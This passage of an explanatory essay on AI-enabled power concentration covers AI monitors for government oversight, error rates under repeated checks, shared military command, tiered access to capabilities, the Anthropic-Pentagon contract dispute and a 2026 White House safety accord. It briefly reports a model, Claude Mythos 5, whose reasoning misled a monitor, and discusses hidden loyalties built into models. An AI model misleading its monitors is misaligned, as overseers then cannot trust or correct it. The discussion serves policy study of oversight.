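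Barak would put more effort into giving powerful AI to the people who oversee the government. An AI monitor can read far more than any inspector, so officials could no longer hide wrongdoing in a large volume of documents. The overseers could also erase the monitor's memory afterwards, which might make it safe to show it secrets that human inspectors aren't allowed to see. He worries that legislatures and courts have been much slower than the executive to adopt AI, and wants journalists and ordinary citizens to have strong models too.

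Forethought wants AI companies to log how people use their models and review the logs for patterns that no single conversation reveals. It also wants AI systems to alert independent people when someone asks for help with a coup. Barak rejects AI whistleblowers, which sound similar, but accepts AI monitors with clear rules about what they may report, so the two positions may differ little in practice. If people decide in advance what a system reports and to whom, the system doesn't have to judge for itself whether to break a secrecy law.

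Erratic errors do less damage to oversight than to refusal, because the overseer decides how many times to run a check. Suppose a parliamentary inspectorate uses an AI to read 100,000 government decisions, ten of which are unlawful. The AI catches 80% of the unlawful decisions and wrongly flags 1% of the lawful ones, so the inspectors receive eight real cases and about 1,000 false alarms. If the AI's errors are independent from one reading to the next, the inspectors can have it reread the flagged decisions and keep only those it flags again. That leaves about six real cases and ten false alarms, few enough for people to investigate.

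A second reading does not help if the AI makes the same mistake every time. Claude Mythos 5's reasoning misled a monitor, for example, and further copies of that monitor would probably have been misled too. Overseers also need the legal power to see the records and act on what they find, because a ruler who has captured the courts can ignore even an accurate report.

### Sharing access and authority

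Forethought's third group of remedies is meant to keep any small group from having the means to overpower everyone else. Armed forces should arrange command so that no single person can direct enough military AI to stage a coup, and should buy their systems from several independent developers. Within an AI company, different teams should control different stages of development, and several people should review all the code. Staff should keep some influence over decisions even when AI could replace them.

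Forethought also wants to share AI's capabilities, but how widely depends on the capability:

| Capability | Who should have access | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic advice | Usually the public | Nobody should gain an overwhelming political advantage |
| Finding security flaws | First the people who protect critical systems | They need time to fix flaws before attackers exploit them |
| AI research | Company staff and auditors | Nobody should be able to build in loyalties that others can't detect |
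| Weapons development | A restricted group, with several government bodies overseeing it | Wide access would itself be dangerous |

The main drawback of sharing access is that it may help terrorists and hostile governments. In the earlier calculation, letting more people use an AI made a coup less likely only if it reduced each attempt's chance of success enough. A biological attack is different because the attacker doesn't need to be stronger than everyone else. Suppose each person with access has a 0.1% chance of attempting one and a 20% chance of succeeding if they try. The risk of at least one successful attack is then about 0.2% if ten people have access, and about 4% if 200 do. Giving defenders better AI might reduce the chance of success, but it isn't guaranteed to.

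Barak expects AI to help defenders more than attackers in cybersecurity, but is less sure about biology. He sees models' refusals to answer dangerous biological questions as a temporary measure while better defences are developed, because openly available models will eventually be able to answer them. He would therefore accept narrow restrictions for specific, measurable risks, but not a rule that reserves the best AI for a select group. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung see a similar trade-off in publishing a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. Publishing the weights lets more people misuse the model and makes its safety training easy to remove, but it also helps independent safety researchers and prevents a few companies from keeping powerful AI to themselves.

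Erratic behaviour hardly weakens this safeguard, because the would-be ruler's AI makes mistakes too. But erratic systems make shared authority slower and more frustrating. If three AI systems have to approve every military order, and each independently blocks 5% of lawful orders by mistake, together they will block about 14%. In a war, commanders would have a good reason to ask for the checks to be removed, and a would-be ruler could give the same reason.

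Forethought acknowledges that a powerful leader could remove many of the safeguards it proposes, and that costly ones are easier to remove. It still expects them to help, partly because some leaders may never consider seizing power unless they see a clear opportunity.

### When central control creates the other danger

People who mainly fear losing control of AI have reasons to want a single national or international project, because it would end the race between companies and leave fewer people handling the most dangerous models. But people who fear a human takeover have reasons to oppose it. Forethought warns that outsiders could not check a project far ahead of them for hidden loyalties. Without competitors, the project would also lack a commercial reason to share its best models, and the government and army would depend on one supplier. Forethought would avoid centralisation unless it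 were necessary to reduce other risks.

The two aims don't always conflict, since governments could slow AI development without merging the projects. Barak warns that intrusive inspections to enforce a pause could themselves concentrate power. But he was pleasantly surprised that a plan by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, combines a slowdown with fully open research and wide access to AI.

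A dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, described in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), shows how hard it can be to divide authority between a company and a government. Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Pentagon to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts, and in February he gave Anthropic three days to accept such a term. The company refused. In March, Hegseth declared Claude a supply-chain risk, and the Pentagon ordered the removal of Anthropic's products within 180 days.

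On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the exclusion by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and conflicts with a California court's decision on a parallel designation. On 20 November, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, since it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

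Nothing in the case suggests that anyone was planning to seize power, but it matters because Forethought considers contracts between AI companies and governments a particularly promising safeguard. Such contracts can give each side a veto over dangerous uses, but a company's veto is weaker if the government can exclude it for using the veto and buy from a supplier that won't. A contract that allows any lawful use also protects the public no better than the law does, and Barak observes that existing limits on government power were not designed for what AI can do in areas such as mass surveillance.

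The Pentagon's argument is also about concentrated power. According to Hall, Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize a veto over the military's operational decisions. If the military needs a company's permission to act, an unelected executive has some control over national defence. Buying from several developers would reduce that control, but it would also make any one developer's refusal easier to ignore.

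The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the leaders of six AI companies signed on 29 September 2026, mostly concerns the behaviour of the AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers. Each company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an independent auditor, and put a committee of independent directors in charge of oversight. Mascellino mentions the dangers of cyber, biological and chemical threats, and of models that break into computer systems without anyone intending it, but does not mention misuse by a company's own leaders.

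The accord creates no legal requirements. Trump called it morally binding, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start", as Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. The companies have since agreed on dates, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December they are to form the internal teams, hire the auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum standards in place, and they aim to hold a board committee meeting by then. As of 6 December, the commitments were still voluntary and the auditors had no deadline for finishing their work.

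Auditors and independent directors could also help to prevent a human takeover if that were part of their job. Forethought proposes giving auditors access to a model's internal workings, its training data and ideally the training code, so that they could look for hidden loyalties. It also wants security measures that hold against a company's most senior executives, which an independent board committee would be well placed to demand. But all four layers of the accord apply to companies, so they would place no new check on a head of government who uses the companies' models.
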